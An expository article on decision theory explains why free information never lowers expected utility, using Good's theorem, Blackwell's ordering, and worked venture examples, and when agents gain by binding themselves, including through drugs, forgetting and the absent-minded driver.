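# When expected-utility agents with fixed preferences would pay to avoid information or bind themselves

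## What do information, commitment and fixed preferences mean in decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent as anything capable of deliberation and action, usually a person. The orthodox version of the theory, expected utility theory, rests on a single rule. For each available act, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total.

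An agent that follows this rule seems to have no reason to avoid free information, since it can always learn a fact and then do what it would have done anyway. Extra options seem just as harmless, because nobody has to take them. Yet people do pay to avoid medical results, and Homer's Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not stay with the Sirens. Would an expected-utility agent with fixed preferences ever have reason to do the same? The answer depends on what exactly counts as information, an option and a change in preferences, and a small example is enough to make these terms precise.

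### A venture with two possible results

An agent can invest in a venture or decline. Investing yields +10 if business conditions turn out good and −8 if they turn out bad. Declining yields 0 either way. The agent assigns good conditions a probability of 0.4.

| Act | Conditions good (0.4) | Conditions bad (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +10 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

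The 0.4 is a credence, which *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) defines as a number for how confident the agent is that something is true. The agent's credences obey the laws of probability, so its credence in bad conditions must be 0.6. The payoffs are utilities, numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of investing is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−8) = −0.8. Declining is worth 0, so the agent declines. The acts open to the agent at a given moment make up its menu, which here consists of investing and declining.

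Utilities represent what the agent would trade for what, though it does no harm to picture the payoffs as money. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, measured utilities using lotteries. Declining lies 8/18, or 4/9, of the way up the scale from −8 to +10, so the agent would be indifferent between declining and a lottery with a 4/9 chance of the good result and a 5/9 chance of the bad one. It will invest only if its credence in good conditions rises above 4/9, about 0.44. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If we add 8 to every payoff, investing is worth 7.2 and declining is worth 8, so the agent still declines.

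Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when such numbers exist. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not run in a circle. However bad an outcome is, the agent must be willing to accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for a possible gain. When two lotteries share a component, the agent must compare them by the parts that differ, a condition called Independence. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, whether or not it ever calculates it.

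Now suppose a forecast is available. It is favourable three times in four when conditions are going to be good, and one time in four when they are going to be bad. Before reading it, the agent gives a credence of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to "good conditions and a favourable forecast", and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to "bad conditions and a favourable forecast". If the forecast is favourable, the agent's new credence in good conditions is 0.30 / 0.45, or 2/3. Updating in this way, so that the new credences are the old ones conditional on what the agent has learned, is called conditionalisation. Investing is now worth 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 8 = 4, so the agent invests. If the forecast is unfavourable, its credence in good conditions falls to about 0.18, investing is worth about −4.7, and it declines.

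A decision tree lays these moves out in order. At the root, the agent chooses whether to read the forecast. If it does, the tree forks into a favourable forecast (probability 0.45) and an unfavourable one (probability 0.55), and at the end of each fork the agent chooses between investing and declining. If it does not, it makes that choice with its old credences. In Meacham's formal version, every choice point includes the agent's current credences, utilities and menu. Information changes the credences from one point to the next, commitment changes the menu, and fixed preferences mean that the utilities stay the same.

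The example assumes that nothing the agent does, including reading the forecast, affects whether conditions are good. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard one in economics, built in this assumption by defining states of the world as things outside the agent's control. Meacham's version of the formula leaves open how to define the probability of an outcome given an act. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of the outcome conditional on the agent's doing the act, while causal decision theorists use, roughly, the probability that the act would bring about the outcome. Both get −0.8 for the venture.

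### Instrumental and intrinsic value

The agent in the example wants the forecast only because a favourable result would lead it to invest when it would otherwise have declined. This value is instrumental, meaning that it comes from making better decisions. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes the standard economic view that information has no other kind of value.

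Information can also have intrinsic value, which means that people like or dislike knowing it for its own sake. Golman and colleagues cite a study of investors who were more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend when the stock market was up. The market was closed, so logins after the first couldn't reveal anything new, and the investors logged in again because they enjoyed looking. Other people dread looking, so they avoid the information.

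Options can also have both kinds of value. A traveller may want a ticket with a flexible date for the instrumental reason that her meeting might move. She may also like feeling free to change her mind. A diner who would order the salad in any restaurant may still prefer one that serves no burgers, because resisting a burger spoils the meal.

Expected utility theory can accommodate all these tastes. Golman and colleagues see nothing inherently irrational in avoiding information that one suspects will make one miserable, and they count the pleasure or pain of a belief as a legitimate part of welfare. But such intrinsic value makes avoidance easy to explain, since an agent who would be hurt by knowing will pay something not to know. The harder question concerns information that is free in a strict sense, meaning that it costs nothing to get, removes no option, and leaves every payoff as it would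 have been had the agent ignored it. A genetic test that raises the patient's insurance premium is not free in this sense, even if the clinic charges nothing.

### Declining, not caring and paying to avoid

Most failures to collect information are unremarkable. An agent should turn down a consultant's forecast if the fee is more than the agent expects to gain from it. The same is true if the agent has better uses for the time and attention the forecast would take.

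An agent is indifferent to free information when no result would change its choice. A much weaker forecast might be favourable 50 per cent of the time when conditions are good and 45 per cent when they are bad. A favourable result would then raise the agent's credence in good conditions only to about 0.43, short of the 4/9 it needs before it will invest. The agent would decline to invest whatever the result, so it has no reason to read the forecast or to avoid reading it.

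The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility in the standard case. An agent that pays to avoid such information must therefore be outside the standard case or making a mistake.

The three behaviours are easy to confuse in practice, because all of them end with somebody not knowing something. Golman and colleagues therefore set two conditions for "active avoidance". The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. A survey they cite, by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake, shows why the second condition matters. Among people at high risk of HIV who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result, and only 23 per cent of those gave fear as their reason. Some of the rest may not have thought the result worth a trip to the test centre.

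Charging people to avoid information gives cleaner evidence. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues also review, Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two herpes viruses. Five per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16 per cent did so for the second, which most participants regarded as more serious. Neither a wish to save money nor indifference to the result explains giving up $10. We cannot identify the motive from the payment alone, but the higher percentage for the more threatening result suggests dread. If dread was the motive, this would be a case of intrinsic value.

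The same distinctions apply to options. If the venture's promoter offers to hold a place open for a month for a fee, an agent that refuses may only think the fee is too high. Suppose instead that the promoter withdraws an offer to invest at double the stake, with payoffs of +20 and −16. That act was worth −1.6 on the agent's present credences, so the agent loses nothing if nothing it might learn in the meantime could make the larger stake attractive. It would be odd, though, for the agent to pay the promoter to remove "invest" from its menu when it could keep the option and not use it.

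A commitment is an act that removes some of the agent's own later options or attaches a penalty to them. The agent may commit to influence other people, as when a buyer arranges to be unable to pay more than a certain price. A commitment is self-binding when the agent makes it to control its own later choice.

Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding oneself". In the first, an agent has extra acts available, each leading to the same result as following some plan would have. In the second, which the phrase can also have in ordinary speech, the agent has the same acts available as anyone else but more willpower to stick to a plan. He argues that willpower makes no difference to an agent that always chooses as decision theory requires. If its plan accords with the theory, carrying it out gives the same result as following the theory. If the plan violates the theory, the agent cannot carry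 it out and still always choose as the theory requires. So when decision theorists ask whether such an agent would gain by binding itself, they mean by using extra acts, such as signing a contract or being tied with a rope.

### What stays fixed

An agent has fixed utilities if it ranks outcomes by the same utility function every time it chooses. Its beliefs can still change, and its ranking of acts can change with them. The agent in the example preferred declining to investing until the favourable forecast changed its beliefs, and then it preferred investing. It preferred +10 to 0 and 0 to −8 throughout.

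Present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever is immediate, does violate the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever she has a chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. She prefers the larger, later reward while both are distant, but her preference reverses as the smaller one comes within reach, even though she has learned nothing new.

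Stability alone is not enough either. Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Jay, who prefers a stimulating, badly paid job to a middling one, and the middling one to a dull, well-paid one, but the dull job to the stimulating one. Jay might hold these preferences for life, but no utility function fits them because they form a cycle.

It is harder to decide how finely to describe an outcome. An agent that cares about keeping its word does not value "invested" and "invested after promising not to" equally, so it makes sense to treat them as two outcomes, each with its own utility. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theorist who may add regret, risk or context to an outcome's description whenever a choice looks inconsistent can explain away almost any violation of the theory. The assumption of fixed utilities is therefore meaningful only if the outcomes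 and their utilities are settled before the choices begin.

An agent moving through a decision tree can be sophisticated or naive. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will choose later and takes that into account when choosing now. A naive agent starts on whichever path looks best and assumes that its later self will follow it. The present-biased saver is naive if she saves nothing today because she intends to start next month. She is sophisticated if she foresees that she won't start next month either and therefore arranges an automatic deduction.

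Dynamic consistency means that the plan that is best beforehand is still best at each later point of choice. The plan "Read the forecast, and invest if it is favourable" meets this condition. When a favourable forecast arrives, the agent values investing at 4, as it could have worked out at the start. The saver's plan does not meet the condition, because it is no longer best when the first deposit is due.

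### Agents and people

Expected utility theory can be used to say how people should choose or to predict how they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* covers the first use, but classical economics has often used the theory for the second as well. People avoid information and bind themselves fairly often, for various reasons. Golman and colleagues find that some reasons for avoiding information fit standard theory, mainly strategic ones, since ignorance can work as a commitment towards other people. Other reasons fit less well, most importantly that beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves.

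An agent with fixed utilities and no feelings about knowledge as such is therefore a useful comparison for a person. If that agent would still pay to stay ignorant or to have fewer options, the reason cannot be dread, temptation or a change in preferences. A negotiator who leaves a file unopened may be afraid of what is in it, or she may be bargaining well, and we need some theory to say when the second explanation is possible.

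## Why does free information never lower expected utility in the standard case?

Suppose the agent with the venture can run a free test before it decides. The test gives the right result 80 per cent of the time, whether conditions are good or bad. The agent can ignore the result, so it seems to lose nothing by running the test.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, made this argument exact by comparing plans. A plan assigns one of the original acts to each possible result. Two acts and two results give four plans:

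| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Invest whatever the result | −0.8 |
| Decline whatever the result | 0 |
| Invest only if the result is favourable | 2.24 |
| Invest only if the result is unfavourable | −3.04 |

The first two plans are the agent's original acts, so the best plan cannot be worse than the best original act. In this example, it is better. The agent's credence in "good conditions and a favourable result" is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and its credence in "bad conditions and a favourable result" is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so investing only on a favourable result is worth 0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 8 = 2.24.

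In practice, the agent sees the result and then chooses whatever looks best, rather than following a plan picked in advance, so the argument also needs these later choices to match the best plan. They do in the venture. A favourable result raises the agent's credence in good conditions to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, well above the 4/9 it needs before it will invest. An unfavourable result lowers it to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, and the agent declines. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) proved that finding the best act after each result and comparing whole plans always lead to the same course of action. They preferred to find the best act after each result and then average, which they called preposterior analysis, because it is often easier.

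### From Ramsey to Good

Good's 1967 note answered a puzzle about probability. Ten years earlier, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. If so, both figures are correct, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the puzzle to John Maynard Keynes, who called it "highly perplexing" in 1921, and before him to C. D. Broad.

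Good answered that the second figure is a better guide to action because free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. His proof concerns collecting more evidence, while Ayer had asked about using evidence that one already has. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself a free observation.

Others had reached the result before Good. Frank Ramsey wrote two manuscript pages on the question in the 1920s, probably in response to Keynes. The philosopher Brian Skyrms came across them in 1986, and they appeared in print as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage included a proof in his 1954 book. Good cited Raiffa and Schlaifer's work as a partial forerunner.

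### The proof

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out Good's proof in a few lines. Here P stands for the agent's credences before the test, h for the possible conditions, e for the possible results, a for the acts on the menu, and u(a, h) for the utility of act a in conditions h.

1. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility. Choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).
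2. An agent that first sees result e has a new credence P(h | e) in each h, and takes the act that is best by those credences. Its choice is then worth maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).
3. Beforehand, the agent does not know which result it will see, so it takes an average weighted by the probability of each. Learning first is worth Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).
4. P(e) × P(h | e) equals P(h and e), the credence that conditions are h and the result is e. Learning first is therefore worth Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h).
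5. Exactly one result will occur, so P(h) is the sum of P(h and e) over all the results. Choosing now is therefore worth maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h).
6. Let a* be the best act for an agent that chooses now. For each result e, the best act given e contributes at least as much to the total as a* does. Adding up over the results, the amount in line 4 is at least the amount in line 5.

Lines 4 and 5 contain the same numbers and differ only in the order of two operations. An agent that learns first picks the best act for each result and then adds up the numbers, while an agent that chooses now must add them up first and pick one act for all the results. So the average of the best expected utilities after learning is at least as high as the best of the average expected utilities. In the venture, the first is 2.24 and the second is 0. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gets this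 inequality backwards in words, although its formulas are the usual ones.

The gain is zero if a* is still among the best acts after every result, and positive otherwise. *Sequential Decisions* accordingly states the theorem in a strict form, in which waiting for a free result is strictly better if the result might change the decision. A change between tied acts does not count. If investing and declining had equal expected utility after a favourable result, the agent might switch to investing but would gain nothing.

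Ahmed and Salow explain line 6 with a comparison to tax policy. In their example, the US government wants to maximise the total net income of its citizens and has a list of tax regimes to choose from. It could apply one regime to the whole country, or it could apply the best regime for each state in that state. In each state, the second scheme does at least as well as any single regime would. Everybody lives in exactly one state, so the second scheme also does at least as well in the country as a whole. Each US state corresponds to a possible result of the test, and its share of the population corresponds to the probability of that result.

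Ramsey's version of the proof relies on a graph with the agent's credence in good conditions on the horizontal axis and the expected utility of its best act on the vertical axis. For the venture, the graph is flat at 0 until the credence reaches 4/9, and then climbs in a straight line to 10. The test moves the agent from a credence of 0.4 to either 0.73, with a chance of 0.44, or 0.14, with a chance of 0.56. The height of the graph is about 5.09 at 0.73 and 0 at 0.14. The new credences average 0.4, the same as the old one, and the heights average 2.24, while the height of the graph at 0.4 is 0. These averages give a point on the straight line between the two points the test can lead to. Since the graph never bends downwards, that line can't pass below it, so the gain from the test can't be negative.

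Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its action by small amounts and that the best action changed with every change in credence. His graph therefore curves upwards everywhere, and any relevant evidence has positive value. With only two acts, the graph has straight stretches. The weak forecast that could raise the agent's credence only to 0.43 was relevant to business conditions but had no value, because every possible result left the agent on the same flat stretch.

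### How much a test is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning minus the expected utility of choosing without learning, both judged beforehand. The venture is worth 0 to an agent that learns nothing, which makes the subtraction trivial. With perfect information the agent would invest in good conditions and decline in bad ones, so the information is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Less accurate tests are worth less:

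| Accuracy of the test | Chance of a favourable result | Credence in good conditions if favourable | Credence in good conditions if unfavourable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| 54% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |

If the payoffs are sums of money that the agent values in proportion to their size, the last column gives the most it should pay for each test. No research into business conditions is worth more than 4 to the agent. A favourable result persuades the agent to invest only if the test is right more than 6/11 of the time, or about 54.5 per cent. A less accurate test is worth nothing unless it is wrong so often that the agent should invest when the result is unfavourable. For example, a test that the agent knows is wrong 80 per cent of the time is worth 2.24, the same as one that is right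 80 per cent of the time.

The value of the same information depends on the agent's credences. Perfect information is worth most, about 4.44, to an agent whose credence in good conditions is 4/9, because that agent is indifferent between investing and not investing. It is worth only 0.8 to an agent that is 90 per cent confident of good conditions, who would invest anyway.

Information can also change how much an agent does. In an example of Savage's, a shopper is deciding whether to buy up to three pounds of grapes, which may turn out poor, fair or excellent with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With his figures, one pound is the best purchase and has an expected utility of 1. If the shopper could find out the quality first, she would buy no poor grapes, one pound of fair ones or three pounds of excellent ones, for utilities of 0, 1 and 6. Her expected utility would then be 2, so knowing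 the quality adds 1 to her expected utility.

### An average judged beforehand

The agent will not necessarily be glad it ran the test. If it uses the 80 per cent test, there is a 0.32 chance that it makes 10 it would otherwise have missed, and a 0.56 chance that the result is unfavourable and it declines, as it would have done without the test. There is also a 0.12 chance that the result is favourable in bad conditions, in which case the agent invests and loses 8. In that last case the agent is misled by a true report, because the test did come out favourable. As Ahmed and Salow note, under the theorem listening is better only in expectation, by the credences the agent has beforehand.

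Those credences may be badly wrong. Suppose the agent believes the test is 80 per cent accurate, but it is really no better than a coin toss. The agent will then invest at random half the time, and if it is right about the 0.4 chance of good conditions, it will lose 0.4 on average. It would have done better not to look, but it could not have worked this out from its own credences.

Hosiasson gave a separate argument for each of the two situations. According to Torsell, her first argument assumes that the agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and it shows that the better-informed agent actually wins at least as much over a series of bets. Her second argument drops that assumption and shows only that the better-informed agent's expected gain is at least as high by its own probabilities. Good's theorem is of this second kind. It concerns what a coherent agent should want,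 and it does not guard against bad judgement about which sources to trust.

### Comparing one test with another

Good compared a test with no test. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one test is at least as valuable as another to every expected-utility agent, whatever its utilities and prior credences. He found that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the second test by randomly scrambling the results of the first, without knowing anything more about the conditions. The 80 per cent test is therefore at least as valuable as a 75 per cent test, because reversing one in twelve of its results at random produces results that are right 75 per cent of the time.

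The easy half of Blackwell's theorem is that if scrambling one test's results can reproduce a second test, an agent with the first need never do worse than with the second. It can scramble the results itself and act as it would have on the second test. The harder half is that if no scrambling works, the second test is more valuable for some decision. Good's theorem is the extreme case of the easy half, where the second test provides no information, because any test can be scrambled into an uninformative one by replacing every result with a blank page.

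Many pairs of tests have no ranking of this kind. Suppose a lenient test is always favourable in good conditions and favourable half the time in bad ones, while a strict test is favourable half the time in good conditions and never in bad ones. For the venture, the strict test gives an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.6 for the lenient test. If the possible loss is 2 instead of 8, the agent would invest without any test, for an expected utility of 2.8. The lenient test raises this to 3.4 because the agent avoids half of the bad ventures. The strict test adds nothing, because the agent would still invest after an unfavourable result. So which test is more informative depends on the decision, although both are always at least as good as no test.

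### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns for certain which result occurred, but people often learn less than that. Suppose someone reads out the result of the 80 per cent test over a bad telephone line, and the agent ends the call either 90 per cent sure that it was favourable or 90 per cent sure that it was not. No statement expresses exactly what the agent heard. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule called probability kinematics, under which the agent changes its credence in each result but keeps its credences conditional on each result the same.

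Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information still never lowers expected utility under Jeffrey's rule. In the telephone example, the agent has a 0.425 chance of ending up 90 per cent sure of a favourable result. Its credence in good conditions is then about 0.67, and investing is worth about 4.04. Otherwise it declines to invest. Listening to the call is therefore worth 0.425 × 4.04, or about 1.72, which is positive but less than the 2.24 it would get from a clear line.

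Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, also dropped Jeffrey's rule and required only that the agent regard the coming change in its beliefs as a genuine learning experience. This means that if the agent were told now that its credence in good conditions would later be 0.67, it would adopt 0.67 at once. An agent that meets this condition expects its later credences to average out at its present one, and Ramsey's graph then shows that the change can't lower its expected utility. The condition doesn't depend on how the change comes about, so it covers someone who merely sits and thinks. It doesn't cover Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to convince him that the rocks were safe and did not trust that future opinion.

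### The premises

Good's proof is valid, so an expected-utility agent can have reason to refuse free information only if at least one of these premises is false:

1. **One probability function.** The agent has a single credence in each proposition, and its credences obey the laws of probability. Every line of the proof uses the same P.
2. **Expected-utility choice.** The agent takes the act with the highest expected utility both before and after learning, by the same utility function, and it is certain beforehand that it will.
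3. **Certain conditionalisation.** The agent is also certain that it will update by conditionalising on whatever it learns. As Skyrms points out, it isn't enough for the agent to be a good Bayesian. It has to know that it will remain one. (His own extension replaces this premise with the weaker condition on learning experiences.)
4. **Partitional evidence.** The possible results exclude one another and cover every case. Line 5 depends on this.
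5. **No effect of looking on states or payoffs.** Running the test does not alter business conditions, or what investing and declining yield in each of them. Skyrms's example of a breach is a comedian who strikes a match to make sure that it is dry.
6. **The same menu.** Every act that was open to the agent before it looked is still open afterwards, on the same terms.
7. **Countable additivity.** If an infinite list of propositions exclude one another, the agent's credence that one of them is true equals the sum of its credences in each. The venture has only two possible conditions and two possible results, so the premise does no work there, but Skyrms assumes it in order to extend the theorem to endless sequences of observations.

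## Can an agent acting alone gain by binding itself?

An agent that acts alone, keeps the same utilities and forgets nothing has almost no way to gain by binding itself. This is the counterpart, for options, of Good's theorem about free information. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou explains that commitment seems redundant if the agent prefers the act it commits to, and irrational if it prefers some other act. Andreou also describes problems of cooperation and self-control in which commitment does help.

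### Why the standard agent gains nothing

Adding acts to a menu keeps the previous best act available, so the best act on the larger menu is at least as good. Removing acts therefore can't raise the maximum expected utility. It lowers the maximum if every best act is removed, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

That settles the matter for a single choice, but a commitment concerns choices the agent will make later. A larger menu doesn't help Ulysses if he will pick the worst option on it. So we also need to show that the agent will later choose what it now wants itself to choose.

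Raiffa and Schlaifer's result, that finding the best act after each test result leads to the same course of action as comparing whole plans, supplies this step. If f(e) is the act that a plan assigns to result e, the plan's expected utility is

Σₑ P(e) Σₕ P(h | e) u(f(e), h).

Each act appears only in the part of the sum for its own result, so the best plan contains, for each result e, the act a that maximises Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h). After learning e, an agent that conditionalises and still has the utility function u ranks its acts by this same quantity, so it chooses the act in the best plan or one that ties with it. The agent therefore achieves the value of the best plan without binding itself, and no binding plan could achieve more.

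In the venture, the agent expects 2.24 if it runs the 80 per cent test and then chooses freely. Suppose it can make one of these commitments before the test:

| Commitment | Expected utility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | – |
| Invest only if the result is favourable | 2.24 | 0 |
| Never invest | 0 | −2.24 |
| Always invest | −0.8 | −3.04 |
| Pay a penalty of 1 for investing | 1.80 | −0.44 |

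The first commitment binds the agent to do what it would have done anyway, so it gains nothing. By committing never to invest, the agent loses 2.24, the whole value of the test, because a test result is useless to an agent with only one available act. The penalty doesn't change what the agent does, since investing after a favourable result is worth about 5.09 without the penalty and 4.09 with it. It only gives the agent a 0.44 chance of incurring the penalty. After seeing an unfavourable result, the agent could promise not to invest without losing anything, but it would gain nothing either.

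An agent with perfect recall can, at every choice, tell apart any two situations that differ in what it has previously observed or done. For such an agent, a plan is best beforehand if and only if the agent never comes to prefer a different one while carrying it out. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes this general result as well known.

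For agents who would later depart from their own plans, the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1956 to treat the person at each point of choice as a separate self who can't control the others. If all the selves have the same utilities and perfect recall, splitting up the agent makes no difference, because any plan that no self could improve by changing its own choice, even at points the plan would never reach, is already the best plan overall.

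### When the later chooser is different

Like Good's proof, this argument assumes that the agent expects to conditionalise, to keep its utilities and to follow its decision rule. Meacham gives examples of agents that lack one of these expectations and so may have reason to bind themselves.

Suppose the agent has to take a drug before it sees the test result. Under the drug it will still value a successful investment at +10, but it will value a loss at 0 instead of −8. It will then invest whatever the result, because any chance of success will seem better than not investing. By the agent's present utilities, investing whatever the result has an expected utility of −0.8. Committing never to invest therefore raises its expected utility by 0.8, although the same commitment lowered the undrugged agent's by 2.24. Committing to invest only on a favourable result raises it by 3.04.

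Strictly speaking, the agent no longer has fixed utilities, but it can foresee the loss using only its current utilities. Meacham's example is someone who values the happiness of sentient beings and expects to later value only money. She would rather spend her life promoting happiness than do whatever she will later want.

By the same reasoning, an agent has a motive to protect its utilities from change. Let u be its present utility function and v the one it would have after the change. For each result of the test, the altered agent takes the act that is best according to v. According to u, that act is at best as good as the one the unaltered agent would have taken. Averaging over the results, the agent never expects to gain from the altered choices, and it expects to lose if any of them would be worse according to u. In the venture, it should give up as much as 3.04 to avoid the drug. Avoiding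 the drug is better than taking it and being committed never to invest, since the undrugged agent can still use the test.

This argument applies only to the agent's own later choices. It doesn't cover the possibility that other people would reward the agent for having different utilities, or that the agent cares about what sort of agent it is. Some changes in utilities are also harmless. If the agent came to value success at 12 instead of 10, it would still invest after a favourable result and decline after an unfavourable one, so it would have no reason to resist the change.

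An agent whose utilities stay fixed may still expect to reason badly. Suppose it knows that, when it reads the test result, it will ignore its prior credence of 0.4 and treat good and bad conditions as having been equally likely. With the 80 per cent test, its credence in good conditions will end up at 0.8 or 0.2, and it will still make the right choice in both cases. With a test that is right only 54 per cent of the time, its credence will end up at 0.54 or 0.46. Both are above the 4/9 at which it starts to invest, so it will invest whatever the result and can expect to lose 0.8, which it should prevent by committing itself in advance not to invest.

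Meacham also describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The plan she likes best is to go and not drink. Since she doesn't expect to carry it out, she should stay at home. If a friend could reliably stop her from drinking, she could go. She might pay for that friend's company, up to the difference in value to her between a sober evening at the bar and an evening at home.

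### Forgetting

An agent can also lose information. In another of Meacham's cases, someone knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Suppose the bet pays 10 on heads and loses 12 on tails. Her credence in heads will then be 1/2, so the bet's expected value will be −1 by her lights and she will turn it down. If she could place the bet now, or bind herself to accept it later, she would gain 10 for certain.

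In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) define the value of recall as the utility a player would get with perfect recall divided by the utility she gets without it. In one of their examples, a chance event picks one of n actions with equal probability. The player sees which action was picked and earns 1 if she then performs it twice. By the second time, she has forgotten what she saw and did, so her expected utility is at most 1/n. With perfect recall she would get 1, so the value of recall is n.

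Another of their players, Lenny, must choose left in the first half of a series of rounds and right in the second half, but he loses his memory after every round. He can do no better than choose at random. With four rounds, his chance of success is 1/16.

Binding would solve both problems. Dory could commit to her second action while she still remembered the first, and Lenny could commit to the whole sequence at the start. Binding would do no more for either of them than a good memory would, because an agent that remembered everything could follow the same plan without being bound to it. A forgetful agent can therefore gain no more from binding itself than it would from perfect recall.

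Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall is never below 1 for a lone player who plays optimally, since she can always ignore what she remembers. They also find that forgetting does her no harm if the problem involves no chance events and she never faces the same situation twice without realising it. With several players, a better memory can leave a player worse off. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies players who profit from committing themselves to forget, but the profit comes from how other players respond.

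In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to any improvement in what a lone agent can tell apart. They compare the agent's best expected payoff with the improvement to her best without it, and look for the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. If a buyer earns 1 for buying a good car or declining a bad one, and 0 otherwise, she expects 1/2 without an inspection and 1 with it. The ratio is 2, and no other payoffs would make it larger. They prove that if the agent has perfect recall, the maximum ratio for learning everything about chance events is always a whole number. The maximum for recovering lost memories can be a fraction, and it is harder to compute.

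### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning his way home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous part of town, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

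If the driver can't randomise, he has only two plans. Leaving whenever he sees an exit gives 0, and always driving on gives 1, so he plans to drive on. Since this plan takes him past both exits, when he reaches one he assigns credence 1/2 to being at each. Leaving now looks worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by driving on. But the first time he reasons this way he is at the first exit, so he leaves there and gets 0. He would have done better to bind himself to drive on.

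Nothing has obviously gone wrong with this driver, since his utilities are the same as they were in the bar and he knew all along that he would reach an exit. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), the economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry note that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives, whereas in the standard argument credences change only by conditionalisation on something learned.

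The driver does better by randomising. If he leaves at each exit with probability q, his expected utility is 4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)². A coin toss gives 1.25, and the best value of q is 1/3, which gives 4/3. Randomising can beat every fixed plan only when an agent may pass through the same situation twice without knowing it. The formula is quadratic in q because the same q applies at both exits. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the general case, in which planning with an imperfect memory amounts to maximising a polynomial in the agent's choice probabilities.

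But the driver may also want to abandon the plan with q = 1/3 once he is on the road. If he follows it, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that, at an exit, he should give probability 3/5 to its being the first. If he then works out the best q for the rest of the trip, he gets 2/3, which looks worth 1.8, against 1.6 for staying with 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is q = 5/9. When he evaluates that plan at the bar, before setting off, it is worth about 1.19, so he would gain about 0.15 by binding himself to q = 1/3.

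Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but they deny that this creates a paradox or inconsistency. They hold that on the road he controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. If it is the first, he will choose again at the second, and if it is the second, he has already chosen at the first. They conclude that he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and decide what to do at this one.

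Piccione and Rubinstein work through this approach, which they developed with help from Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. Suppose the driver expects to leave with probability 1/3 at the other exit. He assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. Leaving now gives 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an average of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on gives 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Because the averages are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from his plan.

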